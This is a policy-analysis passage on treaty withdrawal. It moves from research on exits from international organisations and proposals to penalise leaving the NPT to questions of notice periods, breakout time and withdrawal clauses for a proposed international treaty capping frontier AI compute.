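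*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* (2026), by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, counts 488 exits since 1914 from international organisations, meaning treaty-based bodies with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. About 80 per cent were withdrawals and the rest were forced suspensions. There were three or four withdrawals a year, and they have not become more common. About half of the states that withdrew later returned. By some calculations, governments carry out about 10 per cent of their threats to leave.

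*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) found that withdrawal from international organisations was associated with worse political risk ratings and lower investor confidence. States that left were also less likely to win a temporary seat on the Security Council, and other states were less likely to sign treaties with them. In tests on economic organisations, material losses were limited, as the researchers had expected. They give three reasons: governments choose to leave where they have little to lose, they find substitutes, and some gain by leaving.

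*Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) concludes that these reactions work as a diffuse form of enforcement. That may be true for a government that wants investment and a say in international decisions, but it is less persuasive for North Korea, which had little of either to lose.

Withdrawal is also too common to be a reliable sign of bad faith. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a doctoral dissertation, found more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019 and noted that some of the states most prone to leaving, such as Canada and Sweden, are among those most committed to cooperation.

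### How far this applies to security treaties

Only 9 of Schmidt's 222 exits were from security treaties, so most of the results for "security and economic" agreements come from trade and finance. Schmidt left out bilateral treaties, including the ABM and INF treaties, because the records often do not show who ended them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's sample also excludes those two treaties, as well as the NPT, which has no secretariat of its own. The dissertation found that states leave security treaties less often than economic, labour or environmental ones, so a larger sample will take a long time to accumulate.

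Some of Schmidt's findings suggest that leaving could damage a state's reputation more in arms control. The effect was stronger when a major power left, when the treaty had many members and when the exit was prominent, and leaving the NPT would meet at least the last two conditions. But arms control partners are often rivals who never trusted each other. They make deals because they fear an arms race, and they rely on inspections and satellites to check compliance. Russia, for example, signed the Moscow Treaty with the United States while the American notice to leave the ABM Treaty was still running.

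These results do not really conflict. An 8 per cent drop leaves most ratifications in place, and a count of ratifications may miss subtler costs, such as a partner insisting on stricter inspections or a longer notice period next time. But the 8 per cent is not an estimate of what a nuclear or AI power would lose by leaving a treaty with its main rival.

The danger that others will follow is also hard to estimate from this work. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that most exits don't lead to others, except when an economically or politically powerful state leaves. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more states withdrew by 2017. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow*, found that a withdrawal announcement mainly sways the leader's own supporters, and thinks chains of exits are unlikely. The landmine exits came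 close together, but a shared fear of Russia explains this at least as well as imitation does. Russia's departure from Open Skies is the clearer case of one exit leading to another.

These figures also cover only governments that chose to leave. Governments that expected heavy losses mostly stayed, and counts of withdrawals don't capture their reasons. The losses of states that left are therefore probably smaller than the losses that deterred others from leaving.

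## Proposals since 2003 to attach consequences to leaving the NPT

North Korea lost very little by the act of leaving the NPT, and over the next few years other members looked for ways to attach heavier consequences to any future withdrawal. They made most of their proposals in working papers, which governments submit to the treaty's review conferences and the preparatory meetings before them. Germany and France submitted papers in spring 2004. In 2005 Luxembourg submitted one on behalf of the European Union (some accounts credit Luxembourg alone), and Australia and New Zealand submitted another. The United States, the EU, Australia and Canada returned to the subject in 2007, and the United States and South Korea issued a joint paper in May 2008.

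Nielsen (2008), in *Interpreting the withdrawal clause of the Treaty*, found that the 2007 papers agreed on three points. Leaving should not cancel a state's responsibility for earlier violations. Anything the state obtained for peaceful use should stay under safeguards, and the state should dismantle or return such items if it leaves. The Security Council should respond at once to any notice of withdrawal. The table groups these proposals, and some stronger ones, by how they would work.

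| Mechanism | Trigger | Who acts | Legal authority | What the leaver loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for earlier violations | A violation before the exit | Other members, the IAEA Board, the Security Council | General treaty law | The chance to escape a breach by leaving |
| Prompt Council meeting | Notice of withdrawal | Security Council | UN Charter | A notice period without scrutiny |
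| Advance binding resolution | Any notice, or only a notice that follows a finding of violation | Security Council, before any case arises | Chapter VII of the Charter | The freedom to turn safeguarded plants to weapons |
| Lasting safeguards | The end of the ordinary safeguards agreement | IAEA | A separate agreement, or a Council order | Secrecy at declared sites |
| Return or dismantling | Withdrawal and, in some versions, a violation | The supplier | The supply contract, or a Council order | Imported equipment and material |
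| Supply cut-off | Notice or withdrawal | Suppliers | National export law | Future fuel, parts and services |

### Responsibility for violations committed before the exit

The least controversial proposal is to confirm a rule already in Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under that rule, a state's withdrawal from a multilateral treaty does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation that carrying out the treaty had already created. North Korea is therefore still responsible for hiding plutonium from the IAEA in 1992. In 2004, Germany wanted the parties to confirm this rule. *NPT Article X* (Horn 2005), the American statement to the 2005 review conference, took the same position.

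The rule has little practical effect on a departing state. Other members may demand that it remedy its earlier breach, but they cannot take it to any court without its consent. The rule also does not cover what the state does after it leaves. If its withdrawal was valid, it can then build a bomb without breaking the treaty.

Members have largely avoided applying the rule to North Korea. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, they still do not recognise its withdrawal as legally valid. As long as they hold that view, they do not have to say what obligations a state still has to them after it leaves.

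Some governments have tried to apply Article 70 more broadly. *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a working paper from the Vienna Group of Ten, which now has eleven members, applies the rule to legal situations "related to IAEA safeguards". But Article 70 applies only where the parties have not agreed otherwise, and the standard safeguards agreement ends when the state leaves the NPT, as North Korea's did. Governments that want inspections to continue need a new agreement or an order from the Security Council.

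Germany's 2004 paper also made a much bolder proposal, to deny the right to withdraw to any state that is, or "is alleged to be", in non-compliance. A single hostile government could make such an allegation, and Article X contains no such exception. Bunn and Rhinelander nevertheless wanted the 2005 conference to recommend to the Security Council that a non-compliant state not be allowed to leave. They also mention a milder variant, in which a state would have to show through inspections that it was in full compliance before it could leave.

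### A Security Council meeting on every notice

Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, suggested that a notice of withdrawal should prompt an "automatic review" by the Security Council. Horn set out what the Council might do at such a meeting:

- It would examine the extraordinary events that the state had cited, and look for ways to deal with them short of withdrawal.
- It would ask the IAEA whether the state was meeting its safeguards obligations and how much enriched uranium and plutonium it held.
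- It would consult the state and make clear what steps might follow.

A Security Council meeting imposes no penalty, and any permanent member can still block a decision. The Council met on North Korea in April 2003 but took no action. A fixed duty to meet early and in public would mainly have made it harder for China to keep the matter off the agenda.

A panel of former ministers and presidents appointed by the UN secretary-general made a more useful proposal. It concluded that a notice of withdrawal should lead to immediate verification of the state's compliance, ordered by the Security Council if necessary. Inspectors could then gather evidence during the notice period. If the state refused to admit inspectors despite the Council's order, the Council could at least respond to that refusal.

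### Goldschmidt's advance resolution

Pierre Goldschmidt ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left the treaty. In a paper of January 2020, which Ford summarises, he accepted that Article X made it "impossible" to deny members the right to withdraw. He proposed instead that the Security Council adopt a binding resolution in advance, one that would apply to any state. It would have three main effects:

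- The IAEA would gain wider inspection rights in any state that it found in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations.
- Plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium would stay under "irreversible" safeguards if the state left the NPT.
- The state could not use material or facilities that had been under safeguards to make weapons.

The resolution would also settle when a withdrawal from the NPT counts as a threat to the peace, a question that divided the Council in both North Korean crises. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression before it can impose sanctions. In the broad version of Goldschmidt's proposal, every notice of withdrawal would count as a threat. In the narrow version, a notice would count only if the IAEA had already found the state in violation of its safeguards obligations.

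The best reason for acting in advance is that governments would have to agree on a rule before they knew which of their friends it would affect. Bunn and Rhinelander cite a precedent, Resolution 1540 (2004), in which the Security Council ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, without naming any country. By 2005, a group of experts convened by Stanford and Princeton universities had also proposed something close to the broad version, with escalating measures against any state that left the treaty and used its plants for weapons.

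A Security Council resolution passed in advance would not remove the veto. By Ford's account, declaring a threat would prepare the way for later decisions on specific consequences, which a permanent member could veto. Only the rules on safeguards and on the use of nuclear plants would apply without another vote. The Council could avoid later vetoes by copying the snapback procedure in the Iran deal, so that a fixed list of sanctions would begin unless it voted to stop them. But the permanent members accepted snapback for one country for ten years, and would probably be much more reluctant to accept it for every future case.

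### Safeguards that outlast membership

Before the NPT, the IAEA inspected particular reactors or shipments under agreements that did not depend on any treaty. These are known as INFCIRC/66 agreements, after the IAEA document that sets out their terms. Goldschmidt and Ford want to use them as a backup for NPT safeguards. Ford suggests that every member without nuclear weapons arrange with the IAEA now for safeguards of this type to take over if it leaves the NPT. The Vienna Group of Ten calls them "fallback safeguards" and wants them to cover all nuclear material, equipment and technology that a state acquired for peaceful use while it was a member.

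Under lasting safeguards, a state that left the NPT would keep its nuclear plants but could not legally use them for weapons. If it expelled the inspectors, it would commit a new violation that the IAEA could report. North Korea's 1977 safeguards agreement did not depend on NPT membership, yet it failed to keep inspectors in the country. Lasting safeguards would also do little to find a plant that the state had never declared.

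Germany proposed the broadest restriction, under which equipment, technology and "know-how" obtained through membership would stay limited to peaceful use forever. Inspectors can count fuel rods, but they could not verify the restriction on know-how because they cannot check how engineers use their training.

### Returning what a member imported

France argued in 2004 that a state leaving the NPT should not be able to use nuclear materials, facilities or technology it had acquired from others as a member, and that these should go back to the suppliers. The United States took up the idea in 2005 and added that notice of withdrawal alone should be enough to suspend supplies to a state that was pursuing nuclear weapons or activities outside safeguards. The joint paper of 2008 called on all states to end nuclear cooperation with any country that withdrew.

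Suppliers that reclaimed their exports after a withdrawal would be enforcing a condition of the original sale, because they sold the equipment to a state that had promised never to build a bomb. Horn also points to a precedent in the IAEA's statute, which lets the agency take back material and equipment from a project if the state breaks its safeguards agreement and does not correct the breach. Suppliers also have reason to want this right because the NPT forbids them to help non-nuclear states make weapons. Bunn and Rhinelander note that a supplier might appear to have broken that rule if its exports ended up in a weapons programme after the customer left the treaty.

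This might not have hurt North Korea. Bunn and Rhinelander observe that the reactor that produced the country's plutonium was copied from a public British design, and that the uranium probably came mostly from North Korea's own mines. The Soviet Union had also trained North Korean scientists, but training cannot be returned. The measure would do far more harm to a country that runs imported power stations on imported fuel.

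Even there, a supplier could hardly remove a used reactor, which is radioactive and weighs thousands of tonnes, from a country that wanted to keep it. The supplier could put pressure on the country by ending deliveries of fuel and parts, but this would take months or years to have an effect and would work only if no other supplier stepped in.

Writing the right of return into supply contracts has a clear advantage over the other mechanisms. The importing state agrees to the terms before it receives anything, so the supplier needs neither the Security Council nor a new reading of Article X.

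### What governments adopted

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1887 unanimously on 24 September 2009, at a meeting of heads of state and government chaired by President Barack Obama. It dealt with withdrawal in four ways:

- The Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay, including the events cited in it.
- It affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving.
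- It encouraged suppliers to demand a right of return. The right would apply if the customer ended its safeguards agreement, withdrew from it or was found by the IAEA Board to be in non-compliance with it.
- It urged suppliers to require that safeguards on exported items continue even if the customer ended its safeguards agreement.

Ford describes the resolution as non-binding and as the only result of all these proposals. "Non-binding" is a fair description of the parts on suppliers, since the Council only encouraged and urged them. The Council's promise to address a withdrawal notice without delay is firmer, but it commits the Council only to a discussion.

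The right of return also applies to a violator that stays in the treaty, so a state gains nothing under such a contract by leaving before it is punished.

The 2010 review conference adopted a 64-point action plan by consensus, but none of the points concerned withdrawal. The subject came up only in the president's review of the treaty's operation, which the conference noted but did not adopt. According to the review, "many" or "numerous" states held that a departing state remains responsible for earlier violations, that the parties should consult at once, and that suppliers can consider clauses on the dismantling or return of what they supplied. The review also acknowledged that members disagreed about how other international law affected Article X.

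Nielsen had hoped for more. She suggested that members adopt an explicit agreement on Article X and annex it to the conference's final document, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning. An ordinary paragraph in the final document would carry less weight, because the US State Department held that such documents had no legal force. Ford, then the American special representative for non-proliferation, had stated this position in a 2007 speech. The United States was telling other members this while also campaigning for a common understanding on withdrawal.

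Suppliers have gone further than the review conferences. Under the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 members coordinate their export rules, the supplier and customer governments should agree on other checks if the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards in the customer's territory. A customer that refuses should return the items on request. In 2011 the group added that a state buying enrichment or reprocessing technology must accept permanent safeguards. These guidelines are political commitments that each member applies through its own law. American law is stricter, and since 1978 has required nuclear cooperation agreements with non-nuclear states to include lasting safeguards and a US right to demand items back if the partner ends its IAEA safeguards.

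Competition among suppliers still weakens the rules. Ford complains that only the United States and Japan require their customers to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access. He names China, France, Russia and South Korea as exporters that do not.

### The 2026 review conference

Governments brought much the same proposals to the review conference that opened in New York on 27 April 2026. A month earlier, the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026) set out the position of twelve states, including Germany, Japan, Nigeria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. They wanted the conference to note that states that withdraw remain responsible for earlier violations and that their nuclear material and facilities should stay under safeguards. Their paragraph on the right of return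 repeats Resolution 1887 almost word for word, so they were asking members to endorse something the Council had encouraged more than sixteen years earlier.

The Vienna Group of Ten proposed a set of principles for withdrawal in 2024. Under one of them, members would make every diplomatic effort to change the departing state's mind, including by addressing its "legitimate security needs". Most of the other proposals are designed for a state that leaves in bad faith, while this principle recognizes that a state may leave because it fears for its security.

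The first draft of the conference's outcome document had two paragraphs on withdrawal. When a committee discussed them, Canada asked to keep them and Japan welcomed the language on responsibility for violations, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026). Cameroon supported them as drafted, although it spent most of its time asking for fewer restrictions on nuclear trade. Nobody at that meeting objected.

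The conference adopted no outcome document, so the paragraphs had no effect. On 22 May its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to submit the last draft for adoption because he saw no consensus. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report that a major reason was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping a reference to Iran, which Iran refused to accept. Neither their report nor the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists withdrawal among the disputes that blocked the text.

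The conference's draft rules, which King's College London reprints, allowed a vote. If members could not agree on a matter of substance, the president would wait 48 hours and try again, and a two-thirds majority could then decide. A vote might have saved the withdrawal paragraphs. But the text would have had some value only if the states most likely to leave agreed to it, and they would have voted against it or ignored the result. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also ended without agreement, and the next one is not due until 2031.

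### Why the stronger proposals stalled

One objection is that the proposals would change the terms of a treaty that states ratified with an express right to leave. Ford, who favours penalties, admits that there is something anomalous about this. The usual answer is that the Security Council already had the power to act against threats to the peace. That is good enough if the Council examines each case, but it works less well for the broad version of Goldschmidt's resolution, in which the Council would decide that a withdrawal was a threat before hearing the reasons that Article X obliges the state to give.

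Lasting safeguards and return clauses can avoid this objection if the states concerned accept them by contract. Bunn and Rhinelander also mention that members might voluntarily give up their right to withdraw, at least until the next review conference. That would be fair to everyone, but the states that other members worry about would be the least likely to sign.

Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, object to these proposals because they see the NPT as already unequal. They believe that the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept their promise to disarm, and that penalties for leaving would lock the other members into an unfair deal. Ford replies that non-nuclear members benefit greatly from the treaty because it keeps their neighbours from getting the bomb. He also points out that the proposals often apply only to violators, though he concedes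 that this has not persuaded the movement.

His reply about neighbours explains why most states stay, but it does not address the inequality in the penalties. If one of the five nuclear-weapon states left the NPT, it could veto any action by the Security Council, and it would have little to fear from a return clause because it already has its weapons. The non-aligned objection is therefore strongest against measures that rely on the Council. But Cameroon, Chile, Nigeria, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, all members of the Non-Aligned Movement, have backed text on responsibility after withdrawal.

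Some states' own interests also hindered the proposals. Iran has threatened to leave the treaty, so it had an obvious reason to oppose penalties. At the 2007 preparatory meeting, its procedural manoeuvres held up the agenda until the second week, leaving little time to discuss withdrawal or anything else. Ford adds that Saudi Arabia and Turkey may want to keep the option of leaving in case Iran does. Turkey's support for the 2026 recommendations suggests that it was still willing to accept the milder measures.

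Ford blames Russia and China most. He thinks they tolerate withdrawal, as they do other proliferation that troubles the United States, but would fiercely oppose the exit of an American ally. He may well be right that they are selective, but the United States would be too. Under the broad version of Goldschmidt's resolution, it would have to treat a notice of withdrawal from South Korea as a threat to the peace, even if North Korea had provoked it. A permanent member that accepted such a rule could no longer protect its allies by judging each case separately.

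### Ford's case for a justified exit

Ford asks readers to imagine that American alliances have collapsed and that Russia or China is about to invade a country such as Estonia, Poland or Japan. That country could truthfully say that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. He argues that it would be legally and morally wrong to tell it to accept destruction for the sake of non-proliferation. The case would be stronger if a dictatorship were threatening a democracy.

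Ford overstates the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges said that they could not conclude definitively whether using them would be lawful or unlawful when a state's survival was at stake, but Ford says the Court made clear that it would be lawful. His argument does not depend on the Court's opinion, though. The NPT's drafters included a right to withdraw because they accepted that a member might one day have good reason to use it.

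Ford thinks such cases would be exceedingly rare, and he wrote that no actual or threatened withdrawal had come close. That was several years before the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites gave a member a much stronger claim. Iran would still fail his test, because he considers it a violator with ambitions to dominate its region. He argues that the United States should keep its guarantees credible so that no threatened ally needs a bomb of its own.

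### Penalising every exit or only exits after a finding

The choice between the two versions of Goldschmidt's resolution matters for any scheme of penalties. The table shows how each version would apply to two real cases and three hypothetical ones.

| Case | Penalty for every exit | Penalty only after an IAEA finding of violation |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, March 1993 | Applies | Does not apply, because the finding came 20 days after the notice |
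| North Korea, January 2003 | Applies | Applies, because of the 1993 finding |
| Iran, if it gave notice now | Applies | Applies, because of the June 2025 finding |
| An ally with a clean record that faces invasion | Applies | Does not apply |
| A state with a clean record that built up its stocks lawfully and now wants a bomb | Applies | Does not apply |

A penalty for every withdrawal is simple and requires no finding of a violation. It would cover a state that gets close to a bomb without breaking a rule and then leaves. This case worries experts because the NPT, on the usual reading, lets members enrich uranium and separate plutonium as long as they do not make weapons. But the same penalty would fall on an ally facing invasion, and it would provoke every objection that members have raised.

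Penalising only violators protects the ally and makes the rule easier to defend, since no member can claim a right to escape the consequences of its own breach. But it also gives a state that expects an unfavourable finding a reason to give notice before the Board votes, as North Korea did in 1993. The Board might also hesitate to make a finding for fear of pushing the state out of the treaty.

Ford's model statute is meant to cover both situations through national laws. It would impose mandatory sanctions on a state that left after the IAEA, the Security Council or the sanctioning government itself had found it in violation. It would also impose them without such a finding if that government judged the withdrawal to be a threat. A group of like-minded countries could start at once, without Russia or China. But the statute would also let each government punish rivals and excuse friends, which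 would not help persuade the non-aligned states that the rules were fair.

Under a better rule, every notice of withdrawal would bring a Security Council meeting and immediate inspections, as the UN panel suggested. Penalties would follow only if the IAEA found a violation at any time before the withdrawal took effect, or if the state refused the inspections. Under this rule, North Korea would have gained nothing in 1993 by giving notice before the Board's finding. The threatened ally could leave without penalty if it let the inspectors in.

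The state that built up its stocks lawfully would still escape the penalties. Of these proposals, only lasting safeguards would constrain it, because they would continue to cover the uranium and plutonium it had declared. They would apply equally to the threatened ally, which could then lawfully build a weapon only from material not under safeguards. A rule strict enough to stop an ambitious state will also restrict a desperate one, unless someone decides case by case which withdrawals are justified.

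## Whether an AI treaty should allow exit, and after how much notice

No treaty in force limits the development of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Researchers have drafted several, but no government has adopted one.

The closest thing to a binding AI treaty is the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, which deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit the size or ability of models, and it excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use. Under Article 35, a party can withdraw without giving a reason by notifying the Council's Secretary General. The withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed.

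The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk. In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would reportedly meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, and said they would set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

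After the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the talks mentions this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details or dates, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A spoken understanding has no notice period, so either government could drop it without telling the other.

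### What a departing state would keep

The notice a treaty needs depends on breakout time, the time a state takes to obtain the forbidden capability after it stops complying. North Korea had a reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium when it left the NPT, but did not declare that it had nuclear weapons until almost two years later. A state that left a treaty capping compute might need much less time, because it could keep its chips, data centres, trained models and researchers.

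*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft AI treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, which it defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and groups of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities.

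The training times below indicate what a state could do with the chips it kept. They assume that an H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second in training, which is half its low-precision peak speed, and that the chips work together perfectly and never break down.

| Chips | Time to reach the cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time for a run 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | About two years | About two centuries |
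| 10,000 | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days |

Real training runs would take longer, and preparing them might take months. But if a treaty let members use large data centres to run existing models, they would already have the equipment for much bigger training runs.

A state with chips but no data centre would have to build one. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, which Finke cites, the fastest frontier data centre finished so far took about four months to build. The fastest one planned at a scale of one gigawatt should take twelve months, according to its developer.

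Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are stored in files, so a departing state could keep copies even after giving up its data centres. Some existing models exceed the proposed cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was at about four times the limit. A departing state might also use its models to speed up research on their successors, but how much they would help can only be forecast. The independent experts MIRI cites give median dates from 2028 to 2033 for AI that can automate AI research.

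The state would also keep its researchers. MIRI estimates, partly by counting the contributors named in six companies' publications, that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. It says a few hundred people are probably critical, but bases this on opinion, such as one executive's guess that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model.

Research progress during the treaty is the hardest part to estimate. Finke points out that a cap on compute would not pause AI, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve models trained within the limit. Suppose the compute needed for a given result halved every year. After five years, a run at the cap would match one that needed 32 times as much compute when the treaty began, and a state that left could apply the same gain to far larger runs. Researchers have measured this kind of progress in the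 past, but its speed under a treaty is a guess because nobody could test new ideas at full scale.

MIRI's draft would ban research that makes training more efficient. This would reduce what a departing state took with it, but MIRI concedes that a few researchers with ordinary hardware would be hard to detect. The draft would also ban research on better chips, but then the chips that a departing state kept would not become obsolete.

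Nobody has yet tested the claim that breakout would be faster for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear breakout can also be fast. Before the 2025 attacks, Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for ten weapons if enriched further, and a state in that position might have less left to do than one that must build a data centre. In both fields, breakout time depends heavily on what the treaty lets members keep.

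It is also unclear what a state would gain by exceeding the cap. Physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows what scale of training produces a particularly dangerous model. A state that withdrew could exceed the cap within a day and still be years away from building such a model.

### What the drafts propose

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft with the same cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Its withdrawal clause closely follows Article X of the NPT but doubles the notice period to six months. The treaty would have entered into force once two states had ratified it.

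| | Miotti (2023) | MIRI (2025) | Finke (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | None stated | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Ground for leaving | Supreme interests | Supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| Notice period | Six months | Twelve months | Four months |
| Notice goes to | The UN Secretary-General | The treaty's technical body | Not specified |
| Statement of the events | Required | Not required | Not specified |
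| Planned reviews | Every year | Every three years | Members decide on new terms by the end of year five |

Finke prefers a fixed term because nobody can yet define when frontier AI would be safe to develop. During the five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. But Finke warns that with any fixed date, companies expecting the treaty to lapse would use the last months to prepare for a burst of development.

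Finke chose four months' notice so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of a state outside the treaty. In the scenario, a non-signatory that was far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The notice period should therefore be no longer than the fastest construction time. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, according to a figure Finke cites. A member with a lead of that size could lose it to an unrestrained outsider if it had to wait twelve months.

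As Finke notes, the argument holds only if the members can neither prevent nor predict the outsider's progress. If they could track chip sales and construction sites, they would have more warning and could accept a longer notice period. But if construction became faster, even four months might be too long.

Instead of withdrawing, members could also respond to an outsider by raising the cap together and keeping the rest of the treaty. MIRI's draft makes this fairly easy, because the technical body can change the thresholds unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, vetoes the change. The draft also lets members use force as a last resort against any state that seeks superintelligence, whether or not it has signed. The other members need not join in, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures", according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

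MIRI chose twelve months' notice with a different state in mind, a member that leaves to race ahead. It expects others to follow such a state, so it wants barriers to leaving. The year is meant to give inspectors time to confirm that the departing state can no longer build dangerous systems, and the state would have to help them. MIRI cites the Outer Space Treaty as a precedent for a year's notice.

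The proposed four-month notice period therefore suits a member that has good reason to leave, while the proposed twelve-month period suits the other members when one leaves for a bad reason. The text of a supreme-interests clause does not distinguish between these cases.

### Whether to leave the clause out

Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no state outside the treaty had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. As evidence, Finke cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. But the Washington treaty had a withdrawal clause, which barred leaving only for about the first fifteen years, and Japan left on the first possible date. The precedent supports a period in which no state may leave, rather than a treaty without any exit.

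The best reason to omit a withdrawal clause is that leaving would then be a breach, and other members could respond with countermeasures. A government that cares about its legal record, or has courts and a legislature that do, might therefore stay. A more determined government would probably leave anyway, as the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization without any express right to do so.

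Omitting the withdrawal clause might not fully prevent withdrawal either, because Article 56 of the Vienna Convention sometimes allows a state to leave on twelve months' notice, three times what Finke recommends. Finke also suggests that members could invoke a fundamental change of circumstances if an outsider came close to overtaking them. That argument would probably fail, because negotiators who left out the clause because no such outsider existed would clearly have foreseen that one might appear.

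Fewer countries would probably join a treaty without a withdrawal clause. American negotiators in 1963 thought the Senate would not accept even a test ban without a right to withdraw, and a compute cap would restrict the United States more, because its companies lead the field. Finke expects governments to revise their assessments of AI faster than those in other areas, which makes a permanent promise harder to give. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA. A government with that view is unlikely to sign a treaty it cannot leave.

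A right to withdraw does not reliably lead states to leave openly instead of cheating in secret. The Soviet Union built its radar at Krasnoyarsk, Russia tested its banned missile and North Korea hid its plutonium while all three had that right. They broke the rules and kept the benefits of membership. The record therefore only partly supports the fear some people have that a state without a lawful exit would cheat in secret.

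The withdrawal clause seems to help more with governments that intend to obey the treaty until they can lawfully leave. The United States waited for the ABM Treaty to end before it began building its missile defence site in Alaska. Without a lawful exit, such a government would have to give up its plans or break the treaty. Under an AI treaty, it would struggle to hide a large training run but might be able to hide banned research on algorithms. Secret violations would therefore be a greater risk for MIRI's draft, which also bans such research, than for a simple cap on compute.

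An AI treaty should probably have a withdrawal clause but bar its use for the first few years. The Paris Agreement allowed no withdrawal for three years and then required a year's notice, and the 1985 ozone convention barred exit for four years. The United States still left the Paris Agreement as soon as the rules allowed, but a few years without exits would give inspectors time to count chips and learn how the members' data centres normally operate. If an outsider caught up during that time, members would need a quick way to raise the cap together.

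### What a notice period can achieve

A notice period works only if the departing state keeps complying until the period ends. North Korea had stopped complying before it announced its withdrawal in 2003. An AI treaty would face the same problem if a state shut out the inspectors on the day it gave notice.

If the departing state does comply and its rivals need twelve months to build a gigawatt data centre, Finke's four months' notice could leave them eight months from finishing when the state left. MIRI's twelve months could let them finish by the day it left. Rivals that already had large data centres would need less time. They would mainly use the notice period to find out why the state was leaving and try to change its mind.

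The treaty would still bind the remaining members after the first state left, so they would have to give notice almost immediately to be free at about the same time. Each might do so as a precaution, intending to revoke the notice if the crisis passed, and the treaty could collapse even though most members wanted to keep it. MIRI's draft deals with this danger mainly by making withdrawal unattractive. The Washington treaty avoided such a rush because one state's notice ended the limits for everyone.

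A long notice period also helps a cheat whose victim wants to leave, as the earlier calculation for a five-year treaty showed. In that calculation, each month of the victim's restraint was worth 10 to the cheat, and each month after the treaty collapsed was worth w. The table repeats the calculation with the notice periods from the two newer drafts.

| Notice period | Months in which only the cheat is unrestrained | Value of w above which cheating pays | Net result of cheating if w = 4 | With w = 4, cheating pays if the treaty has less than this left |
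|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8.5 | −216 | 24 months |
| Four months | 16 | 7.8 | −168 | 32 months |
| Twelve months | 24 | 6.0 | −72 | 48 months |

The last column matters most for a short treaty. For the first 28 months of a five-year treaty with four months' notice, the threat to leave would deter cheating by a state that dreaded an arms race. With twelve months' notice, it would do so only for the first year.

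The length of notice matters much less in a long treaty. Over twenty years, cheating would be worthwhile only if w was above about 9.6 with four months' notice, or 9.3 with twelve. MIRI's long notice period therefore fits its unlimited duration, and Finke's short one fits a five-year term. A five-year treaty with a year's notice would be much easier to exploit.

This calculation treats each month of cheating as equally valuable. It therefore leaves out what may be the main danger, that a state could secretly train a decisive system and gain more in one month than in the rest of the treaty.

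A member harmed by another's violation should not have to wait out a notice period. If an AI treaty let that member suspend the cap soon after a finding of violation, as the United States suspended the INF Treaty in 2019, requiring a year's notice for withdrawal would give the violator no extra time.

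## Ways to make leaving an AI treaty costly

A notice period only delays a state's withdrawal, so a treaty meant to discourage withdrawal must also make the state lose something by leaving.

### Who has to act after the exit

The automatic effects of North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT all favoured North Korea. Its safeguards agreement ended without anyone's decision, but any penalty needed a vote in the Security Council, which imposed none for more than three years.

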